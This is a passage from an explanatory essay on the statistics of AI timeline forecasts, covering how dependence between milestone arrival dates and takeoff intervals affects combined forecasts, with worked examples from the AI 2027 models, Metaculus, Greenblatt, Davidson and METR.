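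Both perfect orderings give a chance of 2/3, because neither pairs 5 with 10. The minimum is 1/3, so a reader who tested only the two extreme correlations might wrongly conclude that dependence doesn't matter for this deadline. The pairing that produces the minimum is hard to find by adjusting a correlation, because its ordering is neither consistently positive nor consistently negative.

The problem in the example doesn't depend on its small numbers. Ferson and colleagues list testing sensitivity by varying the correlation among the common myths of risk analysis. Suppose T and D are each normal, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 years, and the question is whether the later milestone arrives by the mean converted date. If their joint distribution is also normal, the probability is exactly 50% whatever the correlation. If they can depend on each other in any way, it can be anywhere from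 12% to 88%.

The construction in Frank and colleagues shows how the chance can get as high as 88%. It pairs the latest 12% of arrivals with the longest 12% of intervals, and pairs the rest in reverse order, so that earlier arrivals get longer intervals. All of the rest then reach the later milestone by the mean date. A forecaster could believe something similar. They might think that in most futures the main uncertainty is which skills AI masters first, so an early AC leaves more to do, but that in about one future in eight research stalls, and both the wait for AC and the interval after it are long.

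The last row of this table applies Frank and colleagues' formulas to the earlier example of two exponential waits, each with a mean of 5 years.

| Dependence | Chance within 3 years | Chance of more than 20 years | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect negative | 0 | 4% | 8.4 |
| Independent | 12% | 9% | 8.4 |
| Perfect positive | 26% | 14% | 6.9 |
| Any dependence at all | 0 to 45% | 2 to 27% | 3.5 to 13.9 |

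No single forecast reaches the ends of these ranges at every deadline. A dependence that makes arrival within 3 years as likely as possible can't also make arrival by every other deadline as likely as possible. In the running example, the upper limits for all deadlines, read as one forecast, would put the later milestone at 3, 6 or 13 years, with a mean of 7.3, but every dependence gives a mean of 11. Zhang and Richardson distinguish between a limit that some dependence reaches at one deadline and a limit that a single dependence reaches at all of them.

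### Narrowing the bounds

Ferson and colleagues recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and narrowing the bounds as evidence comes in. Most analysts instead assume independence until they have a reason not to. Starting with no assumption is sound when assessing the safety of a pressure tank, where underestimating a tail risk can kill someone. For AI forecasts, it leaves ranges too wide to be of much use as a headline estimate.

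Knowing the sign of the dependence narrows the limits only modestly. Suppose the forecaster is sure that, for any two cutoffs, an early arrival and a short interval occur together at least as often as they would under independence. In the running example, the lower limit on the chance within 12 years rises from 1/3 to 4/9, and the upper limit stays at 2/3. For the two exponential waits, the range for the chance within 3 years narrows from 0–45% to 7–45%, and the range for the chance of more than 20 years narrows from 2–27% to 2–25%. The lower limits of 4/9 and 7% are still below the figures for independence, so even positive dependence can make a given deadline less likely to be met than independence would.

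Dependence doesn't matter if the forecaster says only that takeoff lasts between one and three years, with no distribution inside that range. S then always lies between T + 1 and T + 3, so the chance of ASI within 10 years is at least the chance of AC within 7 and at most the chance of AC within 9. An opinion about dependence couldn't narrow these bounds unless the forecaster also said more about the length of takeoff.

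Probability bounds analysis, set out by Ferson and colleagues, extends this to forecasts that are only partly specified. It replaces a single probability curve with a pair of bounding curves, called a probability box, and the true curve can lie anywhere between them. Several published AI forecasts are partly specified in this way. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 90th percentile of ">2050". A reader can run the calculation with the smallest and the largest possible share of probability after 2050 instead of assuming a particular tail.

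The bounds are most useful for finding out which claims depend on how arrival and takeoff are related. With the two exponential waits, the chance of reaching the later milestone within 20 years is at least 73% under any dependence, so someone can claim it is above 70% without assuming anything about that relationship. The limits on the chance within 3 years run from zero to 45%, so anyone who claims it is at least 10% has to defend a view about how arrival and takeoff are related.

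## Chains of several intervals

A forecaster who can't estimate a long interval directly can split it into steps, estimate each one and add the estimates. The AI 2027 forecasters did this twice in April 2025, with seven steps to the superhuman coder (SC) and three more from SC to superintelligence (ASI). Dependence matters more in a chain than with one arrival date and one interval, because every step can depend on every other.

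### How the spread grows with the number of steps

Suppose a chain has n gaps, each with the same standard deviation s, and every pair of gaps has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the total then contains s² for each gap and 2ρs² for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which adds up to

Var(total) = n s² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this:

| Correlation between gaps | Two gaps | Seven gaps |
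|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41s | 2.65s |
| 0.5 | 1.73s | 5.29s |
| 1 | 2s | 7s |

If the true correlation between each pair of gaps is 0.5, a forecaster who assumes independence understates the standard deviation of the total by 18% with two gaps and by half with seven. The error grows because the forecaster ignores the correlation in every pair, and seven gaps form 21 pairs while two form only one.

Negative correlation is more limited, because three or more gaps can't all move in opposite directions from one another. If seven gaps each have standard deviation s and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/6, at which point the total has no spread. Even a correlation of −0.1 lowers the total's standard deviation to 1.67s, from 2.65s for uncorrelated gaps.

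Splitting an interval into steps can therefore make a forecast look much more precise without any new evidence. Suppose a forecaster expects an interval to last 42 months on average and models it with the exponential distribution. The forecaster could treat it as a single wait, or as several shorter independent waits with the same total mean:

| Model of the interval | 10th percentile (months) | Median (months) | 90th percentile (months) | Chance of 12 months or less |
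|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gap with a mean of 42 months | 4 | 29 | 97 | 25% |
| Two independent gaps with means of 21 months | 11 | 35 | 82 | 11% |
| Seven independent gaps with means of 6 months | 23 | 40 | 63 | 0.5% |

If the seven gaps were perfectly positively dependent, the total would have the same distribution as the single gap. The fall from 25% to 0.5% comes entirely from assuming independence. When gaps have a positive correlation ρ, adding more of them can't reduce the total's spread, relative to its mean, below √ρ times the relative spread of one gap. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 71% of one gap's relative spread.

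### Seven gaps before the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's longer model, "benchmarks and gaps", begins when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They define saturation as an average score of 1.5, about what they think the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. Lifland's 80% range for the saturation date ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench may still be unable to do a company's real coding work, so the model adds seven gaps. Each gap ends at a milestone that is strictly harder than the last, which means AI has to cross them in order and no gap can be negative. These are Lifland's estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

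| Gap | What AI has to add | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 2 to 144 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| Specialization | The exact projects AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 |
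| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 1 to 30 |

Lifland's medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months, Jurkovic's to about 33, and those of the forecasting company FutureSearch to about 75. Jurkovic's median is no higher than Lifland's for any gap, and FutureSearch's is higher than Lifland's for six of the seven, so the forecasters' disagreements about separate gaps don't cancel out in the total.

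The model draws the gaps with a positive correlation because, as Lifland and Jurkovic put it, the difficulties of achieving the capabilities "are likely correlated". A footnote gives the correlation as 0.7. The program joins the gaps with a normal copula, so the draw for each gap can come from

zᵢ = √0.7 w + √0.3 eᵢ

where w and each eᵢ are independent draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulation draws w once for the whole future and a new eᵢ for each gap. We can think of w as how hard AI progress turns out to be in general, and eᵢ as a surprise that affects only one gap.

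If seven gaps were independent, the chance of all of them falling in the shortest tenth of their ranges would be one in ten million. With a correlation of 0.7, the chance is about 1.2%. If the model drew each gap independently, most of its simulated futures in which SC arrives very quickly would disappear.

The correlation between gaps also affects the median of the total. If we treat all seven gaps as lognormal and perfectly positively dependent, their percentiles add, so the total has a median of 42.5 months and an 80% range of about 6 to 295 months. With a correlation of 0.7, the median rises to a little over 50 months.

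Lifland and Jurkovic don't explain why they chose a correlation of 0.7, and using it for every pair of gaps ignores differences between the pairs. Lifland estimated the engineering-complexity gap by assuming that it takes about two doublings of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, and then halving the result. The time-horizon gap also depends on the doubling time, so a mistake about the doubling time would affect both gaps. Their correlation could therefore reasonably be higher than 0.7.

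For other pairs of gaps, the correlation could be lower, or even negative. Lifland assumed that by the time AI can do huge coding projects, it has already covered 50–90% of the feedback-loops gap. FutureSearch warned that if AI reached the earlier milestones without strong planning skills, lacking them could become the main obstacle in this gap. An AI that crossed the early gaps quickly by relying on ready-made tests would then have more left to learn.

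### Speed-ups make the calendar gaps depend on each other

The figures above are in months of progress at the 2024 rate. As AI gets closer to SC, it speeds up research, so each of these months of progress takes less than a calendar month. Lifland's median estimate is that SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40 times. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from growth in computing power, which AI doesn't speed up.

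The simulation first adds up the seven gaps. It then moves through the total, raising the speed-up exponentially from its starting value to its value at SC. To see the effect, fix every gap at Lifland's median, start with a speed-up of 1.1 and leave out any change in the growth of computing power. The gaps then take this many calendar months:

| Speed-up at SC | Time-horizon gap (18 months at the 2024 rate) | Last gap (5.5 months at the 2024 rate) | All seven gaps |
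|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16.5 | 3.4 | 34.5 |
| 8.5 times | 15.8 | 1.4 | 27.6 |
| 40 times | 14.9 | 0.4 | 21.3 |

In this example, the gaps have no uncertainty at the 2024 rate, but their calendar lengths still rise and fall together because they all depend on the same speed-up. Randomly combining calendar lengths from separate simulations would lose this dependence, even if the original gaps were independent.

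The method also creates negative dependence, because a longer first gap makes the later ones take less calendar time. If the time-horizon gap is 144 months at the 2024 rate instead of 18, and the others stay at their medians, the six later gaps take 6.6 calendar months instead of 11.8. The speed-up depends on the share of the whole chain that AI has covered, and that share is already 85% after such a long first gap. AI has just reached the same milestone in both cases, but the modelled speed-up is 5 after the 144-month gap and 1.6 after the 18-month gap. It's hard to see why the same abilities should help researchers three times as much just because they took longer to achieve.

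Calendar dates add some positive dependence between the gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that computing power grows half as fast from 2029, and that human-driven progress also slows by half if SC hasn't arrived by about 2028. A long early gap pushes the later gaps into these slower years, which lengthens them.

### The coding error and titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines models. In their reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the forecasters acknowledge that the critique exposed a mistake in how the program calculated speed-ups between the start and SC.

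The forecasters had meant to work with the part of the speed-up above 1, so that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% would be as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The program used the whole speed-up instead. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the intended formula gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

but the program calculated

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

When titotal ran the faulty formula backward, it gave speed-ups below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI had once made research slower than having no AI at all. According to the reply, correcting the mistake made the median date for SC about 9 months later in the forecasters' simpler model, which extends the trend in AI's time horizon. The benchmarks-and-gaps model contained the same mistake. In the example above, the faulty formula cuts the time for all seven gaps from 27.6 months to about 22.

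Errors in individual gaps can partly cancel if one estimate is too long and another too short, but overestimating the speed-up makes every gap too short. A forecaster checking a chain should therefore start with the assumptions that all the steps share.

The models contained another mistake of this kind. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland says the models treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress, which ignores that improvements get harder to find over time. An AI that sped up today's research a million times would still make very little progress if software were already close to its limits. Lifland's correction in May 2025 made the median SC date in the benchmarks-and-gaps model 8 months later. Together with several smaller changes, it moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030.

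The reply also accepts that the forecasters had combined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model badly, especially RE-Bench and the time-horizon gap. Lifland estimated that AI would have a time horizon of between half an hour and 15 hours when it saturated RE-Bench, whether that happened in 2025 or 2031. But the same forecast started with a time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. By January 2031, that trend would reach tasks that take a person about six years, far beyond the month-long tasks needed to cross the time-horizon gap. A late saturation date should therefore be followed by a very short time-horizon gap or none, because adding the full gap counts the same delay twice.

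Titotal also complained that the write-up implied the simulation used a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, when the forecasters had entered their own dates. The curve pointed to 2026, several years before the end of Lifland's range. The forecasters replied that they had published their dates and a reason for adjusting the curve, but agreed they could have been clearer.

They were less willing to accept that the model was too complicated for so little data. They argued that leaving out a factor would only mean adjusting for it by intuition. That is a fair reason to include AI's effect on research, which could change the date by years. It is a weaker reason to include small gaps such as parallel projects and specialization, whose medians total only about three months. Each of those gaps also requires assumptions about how it depends on the other six.

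A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that people are poor judges of what a task requires, so they tend to discover more gaps after AI crosses the original ones. The response was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far short of superhuman coding. The model includes a seventh gap for anything the forecasters overlooked, but Lifland's median for it is 5.5 months and FutureSearch's is almost 15. If the list is still incomplete, the forecast is too early, because a missing gap can only add time.

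The AI Futures Project replaced both this model and the AI 2027 takeoff model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old models had, in significant part because it modeled smaller speed-ups before that point.

### Three stages from the superhuman coder to superintelligence

The AI 2027 takeoff model starts with SC in March 2027 and goes through the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to ASI. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need without AI's help, then applied the speed-up from AI.

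| Stage | Median human-only years | Speed-up at the start and end | Median calendar years | 80% range (calendar years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, with a 15% chance of zero instead | 5 to 25 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.95 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 | 0.04 to 56 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.01 to over 100 |

If a stage takes H human-only years and the speed-up grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work proceeds, the calendar time is

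(H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the step from SAR to SIAR, this gives (19 / 25) × 0.9 / 2.30, or 0.3 years. The last stage needs five times as much human-only work as the SAR-to-SIAR step but takes about half as long, because AI is speeding up research at least 250-fold by then. Lifland told AXRP that applying the speed-up directly is sound here because the speed-up and the human-only time refer to the same stage of research. This avoids the mistake in the original timelines models.

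The table's 90th percentile of 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR must be wrong. It would give SIAR at least a 10% chance of arriving after 2080, but Kokotajlo and Lifland put SIAR's 90th percentile at 2034. The formula converts their upper estimate of 380 human-only years into about 6 calendar years, so 56 is probably 5.6 with the decimal point misplaced.

The three median calendar times add up to 0.76 years, or about nine months. But the median date for ASI is April 2028, 13 months after SC, so adding the medians gives a date four months too early. The difference grows along the chain. It is only about one month at SIAR, because the first two medians add up to about seven months and the median date for SIAR is November 2027, eight months after SC.

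Adding the lower ends of the intervals doesn't give the lower end of the total either, because it assumes perfect positive dependence between the intervals. The lower ends total 0.05 years, less than three weeks, but the 80% range for ASI (June 2027 to beyond 2100) begins three months after SC.

The stages are still strongly related. Kokotajlo and Lifland set a correlation of 0.8 between the human-only time from SC to SAR and the human-only time from an AI as good as a median researcher to SAR. The two periods overlap and end at the same milestone, so it makes sense that they would usually be long or short together. The model then uses the second of these times to calculate both later stages, so the correlation links the stages only indirectly.

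That calculation counts every doubling of the stock of past research as the same improvement, starting from 10 years of research at the median researcher. Let g be the factor by which the stock grows between then and SAR. Reaching SIAR takes twice as many doublings, or another factor of g². Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is that getting from SIAR to ASI takes 1.5 times as large an improvement again, which means another factor of g³. The stock is therefore

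- 10g years at SAR
- 10g³ years at SIAR
- 10g⁶ years at ASI

Their 80% range for the time from a median researcher to SAR is 1 to 25 human-only years, with a median of 5. The table follows those three values through the chain, with the speed-ups unchanged:

| Human-only years from median researcher to SAR | g | Human-only years from SAR to SIAR | Human-only years from SIAR to ASI | Calendar time from SAR to ASI |
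|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 16 days |
| 5 | 1.5 | 19 | 80 | 5 months |
| 25 | 3.5 | 394 | 18,000 | 36 years |

A single uncertain quantity can therefore vary the time from SAR to ASI between about two weeks and 36 years. Simulating the two later stages independently would pair many short SAR-to-SIAR times with extremely long SIAR-to-ASI times, even though both depend on the same g in the formula. The model also varies the size of the last improvement from 0.3 to 7.5 times that of the step before it, which spreads the dates further.

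The weakest assumption is that returns to research stay constant through all three stages. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that returns should fall over time, but hold them constant because they expect little change over a short period. That is easier to accept for a stage that needs 2 human-only years of research than for one that needs 18,000. If returns fall, both later stages will take longer.

The speed-ups are another shared source of error, and the model leaves out their uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 25 for SAR, but one of their methods gave a 90% range of 8 to 139. They multiply 25 by 10 to get the speed-up for SIAR, and multiply that by 8 for ASI, so an error in the first number affects the other two. If SAR's speed-up were 8 and these ratios stayed the same, the last two stage medians would be about 0.9 and 0.5 years instead of 0.3 and 0.16. If it were 139, they would be about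 20 and 10 days.

The speed-up from SC also links the two chains because it shortens both the last gaps before SC and the first stage after it. The timelines model draws this speed-up from a range, while the takeoff model fixes it at 5. Someone joining the chains should draw it once for each simulated future and use that value in both. In the earlier example, a speed-up of 40 instead of 2.5 brings SC forward by 13 months. If SAR's speed-up is always five times SC's and the next stage takes 4 human-only years, the same change cuts the time from SC to SAR from about 10 months to less than three weeks. The joined model then pairs an early SC with a short interval to SAR, so nobody has to choose a correlation between them.

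## How published forecasts get from one milestone to the next

Forecasters who publish dates for more than one milestone get from the earlier date to the later one in four main ways. They add a fixed number of years, date each milestone separately, estimate the interval between the milestones on its own, or simulate both milestones in the same run. The methods differ in whether the later date reflects uncertainty about the interval and whether the interval can depend on when the first milestone arrives.

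### Adding a fixed number of years

In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder (SC) was 2030. He added a year to it and gave 2031 as his median for AI that matches top human experts (TED-AI).

A one-year shift was reasonable. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast from the same month has a median of 13 months from SC to superintelligence (ASI), and Lifland's uncertainty about when SC would arrive spanned far more than that. A fixed shift therefore gives a usable median, and a reader who expects a slower takeoff can use three years instead of one.

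The shift works much less well away from the median. The same takeoff forecast gives at least a 10% chance that ASI comes more than 70 years after SC, but the shift always puts TED-AI exactly one year after SC, whether SC arrives in 2027 or 2045.

Lifland's later dates suggest how much the step between milestones can affect a forecast. By January 2026, he was adjusting the output of the AI Futures Model by hand, and his medians were mid-2032 for the automated coder (AC) and the start of 2035 for TED-AI, two and a half years apart. If he had again added one year to his coding date, he would have put TED-AI in mid-2033. So about a year and a half of the move from 2031 to 2035 came from the longer gap between coding and TED-AI. Some of that increase came from a change of mind about takeoff, and some came from using a different method and starting from AC, an easier milestone than SC. The medians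 alone don't show how much each contributed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo lengthened the AI 2027 takeoff to match the delay before it. This made the takeoff's length depend on the arrival date, but they still gave that length no separate uncertainty.

### Dating each milestone separately

Some forecasters give a full distribution for each milestone but none for the interval between milestones. Ryan Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Besides AC and TED-AI, he dates two milestones based on what Cotra calls parity. AI reaches parity in a field when an employer would be better off firing everyone working in that field than going back to 2020 AI. AI R&D parity applies this test to AI research at the leading company. "AI stack and conflict parity" applies it to everything needed to build and improve AI, including mining and manufacturing,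 and to winning wars.

| Milestone | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 11% | 27% | 39% | – |
| AI R&D parity | 7% | 19% | 30% | early 2031 |
| TED-AI | 4% | 12% | 19% | mid to late 2034 |
| AI stack and conflict parity | 3% | 9% | 17% | late 2034 |

The year-end chances come from *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of the post, and fit what Greenblatt writes. The table omits the summary's medians for AC and TED-AI because they don't fit what he writes. The TED-AI median here is based on his statement that it falls about 3.5 years after his median for AI R&D parity.

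With straight lines drawn between the year-end figures, the curves for AI R&D parity and TED-AI reach the same chance at these dates:

| Chance of arrival | AI R&D parity | TED-AI | Horizontal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | spring 2027 | autumn 2027 | about 6 months |
| 20% | early 2028 | early 2029 | about 1 year |
| 50% | early 2031 | mid to late 2034 | about 3.5 years |

From AC to TED-AI, the distance is about 10 months at the 10% level and 19 months at the 20% level.

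As with subtracting medians, the start and end dates of each gap usually come from different futures, so we can't conclude that takeoff lasts 6 months in an early future and 3.5 years in a typical one.

Greenblatt warns readers about this. His median for the time from AI R&D parity to TED-AI is about 1.75 years, half the 3.5 years between his median dates for the two milestones, and he attributes the difference to skew. Skew may not explain all of it, because the 1.75 years apply only to futures in which parity arrives before 2035, while the 3.5 years come from all futures. Greenblatt expects takeoff to be slower if parity arrives late, so excluding late arrivals also shortens the median interval.

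The vertical distance between the curves is the probability that AI R&D parity has arrived but TED-AI has not, because a TED-AI would also pass the test for parity. Greenblatt puts the probability of parity by the end of 2028 at 30% and of TED-AI at 19%. His forecast therefore implies an 11% chance of being between the two milestones then, and a 63% chance that TED-AI has arrived if parity has. These figures hold regardless of how the interval between the milestones depends on the arrival date.

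Greenblatt's forecasts can also be used to check whether the interval from parity to TED-AI depends on when parity arrives. Suppose the interval had the same distribution for every parity date before 2035, with his median of 1.75 years. If that distribution were lognormal with the spread of Lifland's interval from AC to ASI (σ ≈ 1.41), the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 would be only about 12%. Even if half of the intervals were zero and the rest were long, the chance would be 15%. Greenblatt's forecast is 19%, so his short intervals must be concentrated in the futures where parity comes early. He confirms this in a footnote, saying he would expect a smaller gap to TED-AI if parity arrived in mid-2028.

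TED-AI and AI stack parity, by contrast, could come in either order. TED-AI is slightly more likely by the end of 2028, but less likely by later dates. In the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains that early TED-AI comes with a fast takeoff, in which AI gets extremely capable before anyone has built enough robots. In a slow takeoff, the robots and factories may come first. Although the two medians are close, in many futures the milestones could be years apart, in either order.

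Comparing the gap between medians across forecasters is risky for the same reason. According to Redwood Research, Cotra's medians are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for a milestone close to Greenblatt's AI stack parity, a gap of about two and a half years. Greenblatt's gap is more than three and a half years. Cotra may expect the second milestone to follow faster, or she may give less weight to very late dates. Greenblatt's version of the second milestone also includes warfare, which hers doesn't.

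Surveys can produce much stranger gaps between milestones. The AI Futures Project reports that the 2023 survey of AI academics had a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. These dates are 69 years apart, but little would be left to invent once machines could do every task better than people. The gap probably reflects how people respond to "tasks" and "occupations" more than how AI will develop. Respondents also gave very different answers depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would have a given chance of happening.

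Separate dates are therefore easier to use when one person forecast both together, with both definitions in mind. The later date then reflects that person's beliefs about the interval between the milestones and how it depends on when the first one arrives, although a reader can recover only some of those beliefs.

### Asking for the interval itself

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021) asked how long after a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) the first superintelligent AI would arrive. In late October 2025, the median forecast from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months.

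The Metaculus forecast has a very wide spread. When 320 people had answered, its middle half ran from 8 months to 10 years. Forecasters gave a 1.2% chance to an interval of less than a day and a 12.1% chance to one of more than 50 years.

The definition of the later milestone matters too. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked the same question about a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions, and the median forecast was 22.4 months. That is ten months shorter than the median for a superintelligent AI, though the two groups of forecasters weren't the same.

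Metaculus also asks when the first weakly general AI will be announced. In October 2025, the median was September 2027, and the middle half ran from April 2026 to May 2031. Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in June 2030. But if we fit a two-part lognormal to each set of quartiles and treat the date and the interval as independent, the median comes out around the middle of 2033. The shortcut is three years too early, because both forecasts have long right tails. (These forecasts are over a year old, and the first question is about the announcement of an AI while the second is about its creation, so neither result is a current estimate.)

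People often quote only the median interval between two milestones, which turns a very uncertain interval into a fixed shift. For example, the entry *Superintelligence* in an index to the blog *Astral Codex Ten* quotes a post that places superintelligence "41 months after" an earlier milestone. When 283 people had answered casens's question on Metaculus, the median was similar, at 42 months, but the middle half of the answers ranged from one year to almost 12 years.

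The title of the Metaculus question doesn't specify when weak AGI arrives, so an answer averages over early and late arrivals. By contrast, Metaculus (2022) splits AGI's arrival into periods, such as 2025–2029 and 2030–2039, and asks forecasters how large the existential risk would be in each. The same format would work for the length of takeoff and would give readers the separate intervals they need for a conversion with brackets.

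AI 2027 has the reverse problem, because its takeoff forecast covers only one arrival date, March 2027.

A single prediction market can cover both the date of one milestone and the interval to the next. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as one in which superintelligence and major disruption follow AGI within six months, and traders put the chance of one before 2030 at 20%. If the same traders gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, then 40% of those early arrivals (20% divided by 50%) would lead to a fast takeoff. The same calculation for later arrivals would show whether that share depends on when AGI arrives, which anyone converting a forecast wants to know. This market is too thinly traded to trust, since its prices made a fast takeoff before 2025 slightly more likely than one before 2026. The design is good, however, and forecasters could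 answer questions about both the date and the interval directly.

### Simulating both milestones together

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gets both dates from one set of inputs. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Each run of the model goes roughly as follows:

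1. Choose how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and how much less is enough for 20% of them.
2. Project the effective compute of the largest training run, which grows through better software, cheaper chips and higher spending.
3. As AI gets more capable, let it do more of the research on software and hardware, which speeds up the growth.
4. Record when AI can automate 20% of tasks and when it can automate all of them.

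Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible to him. Running the full model with best-guess inputs gives a takeoff of about 5 years. Across many runs with varied inputs, the median is about 3 years, and the 80% range is 0.8 to 12.5 years, provided full automation happens by 2100.

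Part of the drop from 5 years to 3 comes from removing combinations of inputs that can't both be true. If AI that can do everything needs a training run only 100 times larger than today's largest, the step from 20% to 100% automation can't require a 10,000-fold increase. Removing such combinations lowers the median step to about 2,000-fold. A reader who combined one forecaster's date with another's interval would have no way to notice this kind of contradiction.

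The inputs also make easy AI go with fast takeoff. Besides the smaller step, a company that needs little computing power is still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so it can grow quickly by buying more of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives Davidson's own chances under two assumptions about how much computation full automation would need with 2020 algorithms:

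| Median requirement | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The lower requirement makes full automation arrive earlier and shortens takeoff, which is positive dependence. The model also includes the negative link discussed earlier. The simulation calculates their combined effect, so Davidson doesn't have to decide which is stronger.

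This applies only up to human-level AI. Davidson's best guess for the time from there to superintelligence is less than a year. He reasons that human-level AI would multiply software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency already doubles about once a year. A reader who wants a date for superintelligence therefore still has to add a rough fixed interval to the report's median of 2043 for AGI.

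GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, also bases the requirement for AGI on comparisons with the brain and models the step from 20% to 100% automation, according to the AI Futures Project. METR's Thomas Kwa adds that it tracks how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. With its parameters set to their medians, GATE gives AGI in 2034, but this comes from a single run, so there is no range of dates around it. Both GATE and Davidson's model continue past the point where AI has automated AI research, although the AI Futures Project notes that their developers don't claim to model this period well.

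The AI Futures Model goes further by simulating AC and ASI in the same run and linking early arrival to fast takeoff. But its forecasters' published views differ from its output. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because of possible mistakes in the model. Separately, he raised the chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware and of the wider economy. Both changes are sensible, but they apply to two separate distributions, so readers can no longer tell which takeoffs go with which arrival dates. Kokotajlo sketched his own takeoff distribution by eye and said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

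Forecasters can also reason about shared causes without running a simulation. After METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) moved strongly toward earlier automation of AI research but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterwards. He took the estimate as evidence that better AI adds a lot of research labor, which matters both before and after that automation. It was much weaker evidence about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research later on.

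### The case for simpler methods

A joint simulation requires many guesses, and some of them have a large effect. Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. He points out that changing the one that sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last can move AC from 2028 to 2049. He grants that a complex model can be more accurate, but it is also harder to understand and more likely to fit quirks in the data. Kwa built his own eight-parameter model in about 15 hours, and he takes its results as a sign that the larger model's conclusions hold up fairly well when the model is simplified.

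METR's model stops before takeoff on purpose, but it does produce dates for different degrees of automation, and a small model turns out to be enough to create dependence between them. Kwa assumes that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026. One parameter sets how much effective compute has to grow to automate more. For a model that starts at 25%, the two ends of Kwa's range for it imply:

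| | Growth needed from 25% to 50% | Growth needed from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Automation comes easily | 5-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Automation comes slowly | 100-fold | 240-million-fold |

Kwa draws the basic parameters independently of one another, but the milestone dates that result are not independent. A run in which 50% automation comes late will tend to have a long wait for 99%, because the same parameter delays both.

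The AI Futures Project has also turned to a simpler method for the arrival date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes a model of AC with three parameters: how much AI speeds up coding now, how much it would at AC, and how long the speed-up takes to double. More exactly, the part of the speed-up above 1 does the doubling, so

wait for AC = doubling time × log₂((speed-up at AC − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

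Kokotajlo's median for the current speed-up was 2, and he treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Replacing 2 with 1.04 adds log₂(1 / 0.04), or about 4.6 doublings, to the wait. Readers who disagree with his estimates can easily substitute their own. The forecasters call this the best simple model for AC, but it leaves out research taste, so it can't be used to date the milestones that depend on it.

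Simple methods also avoid some false precision. Adding "about a year" doesn't imply that the forecaster knows the 90th percentile of takeoff. But precision can sometimes be justified. Greenblatt says he changed his dates noticeably within a week and may well do so again, yet he suspects that rounding all his probabilities to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse.

A fixed shift gives false precision because it treats the length of takeoff as known. A rough range for that length, such as a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile, takes only two more numbers and is almost as easy to follow. A reader can then combine the range with a simple model of the arrival date and try different assumptions about how the two depend on each other. This is less informative than a good joint simulation, but its weak points are easier to find.

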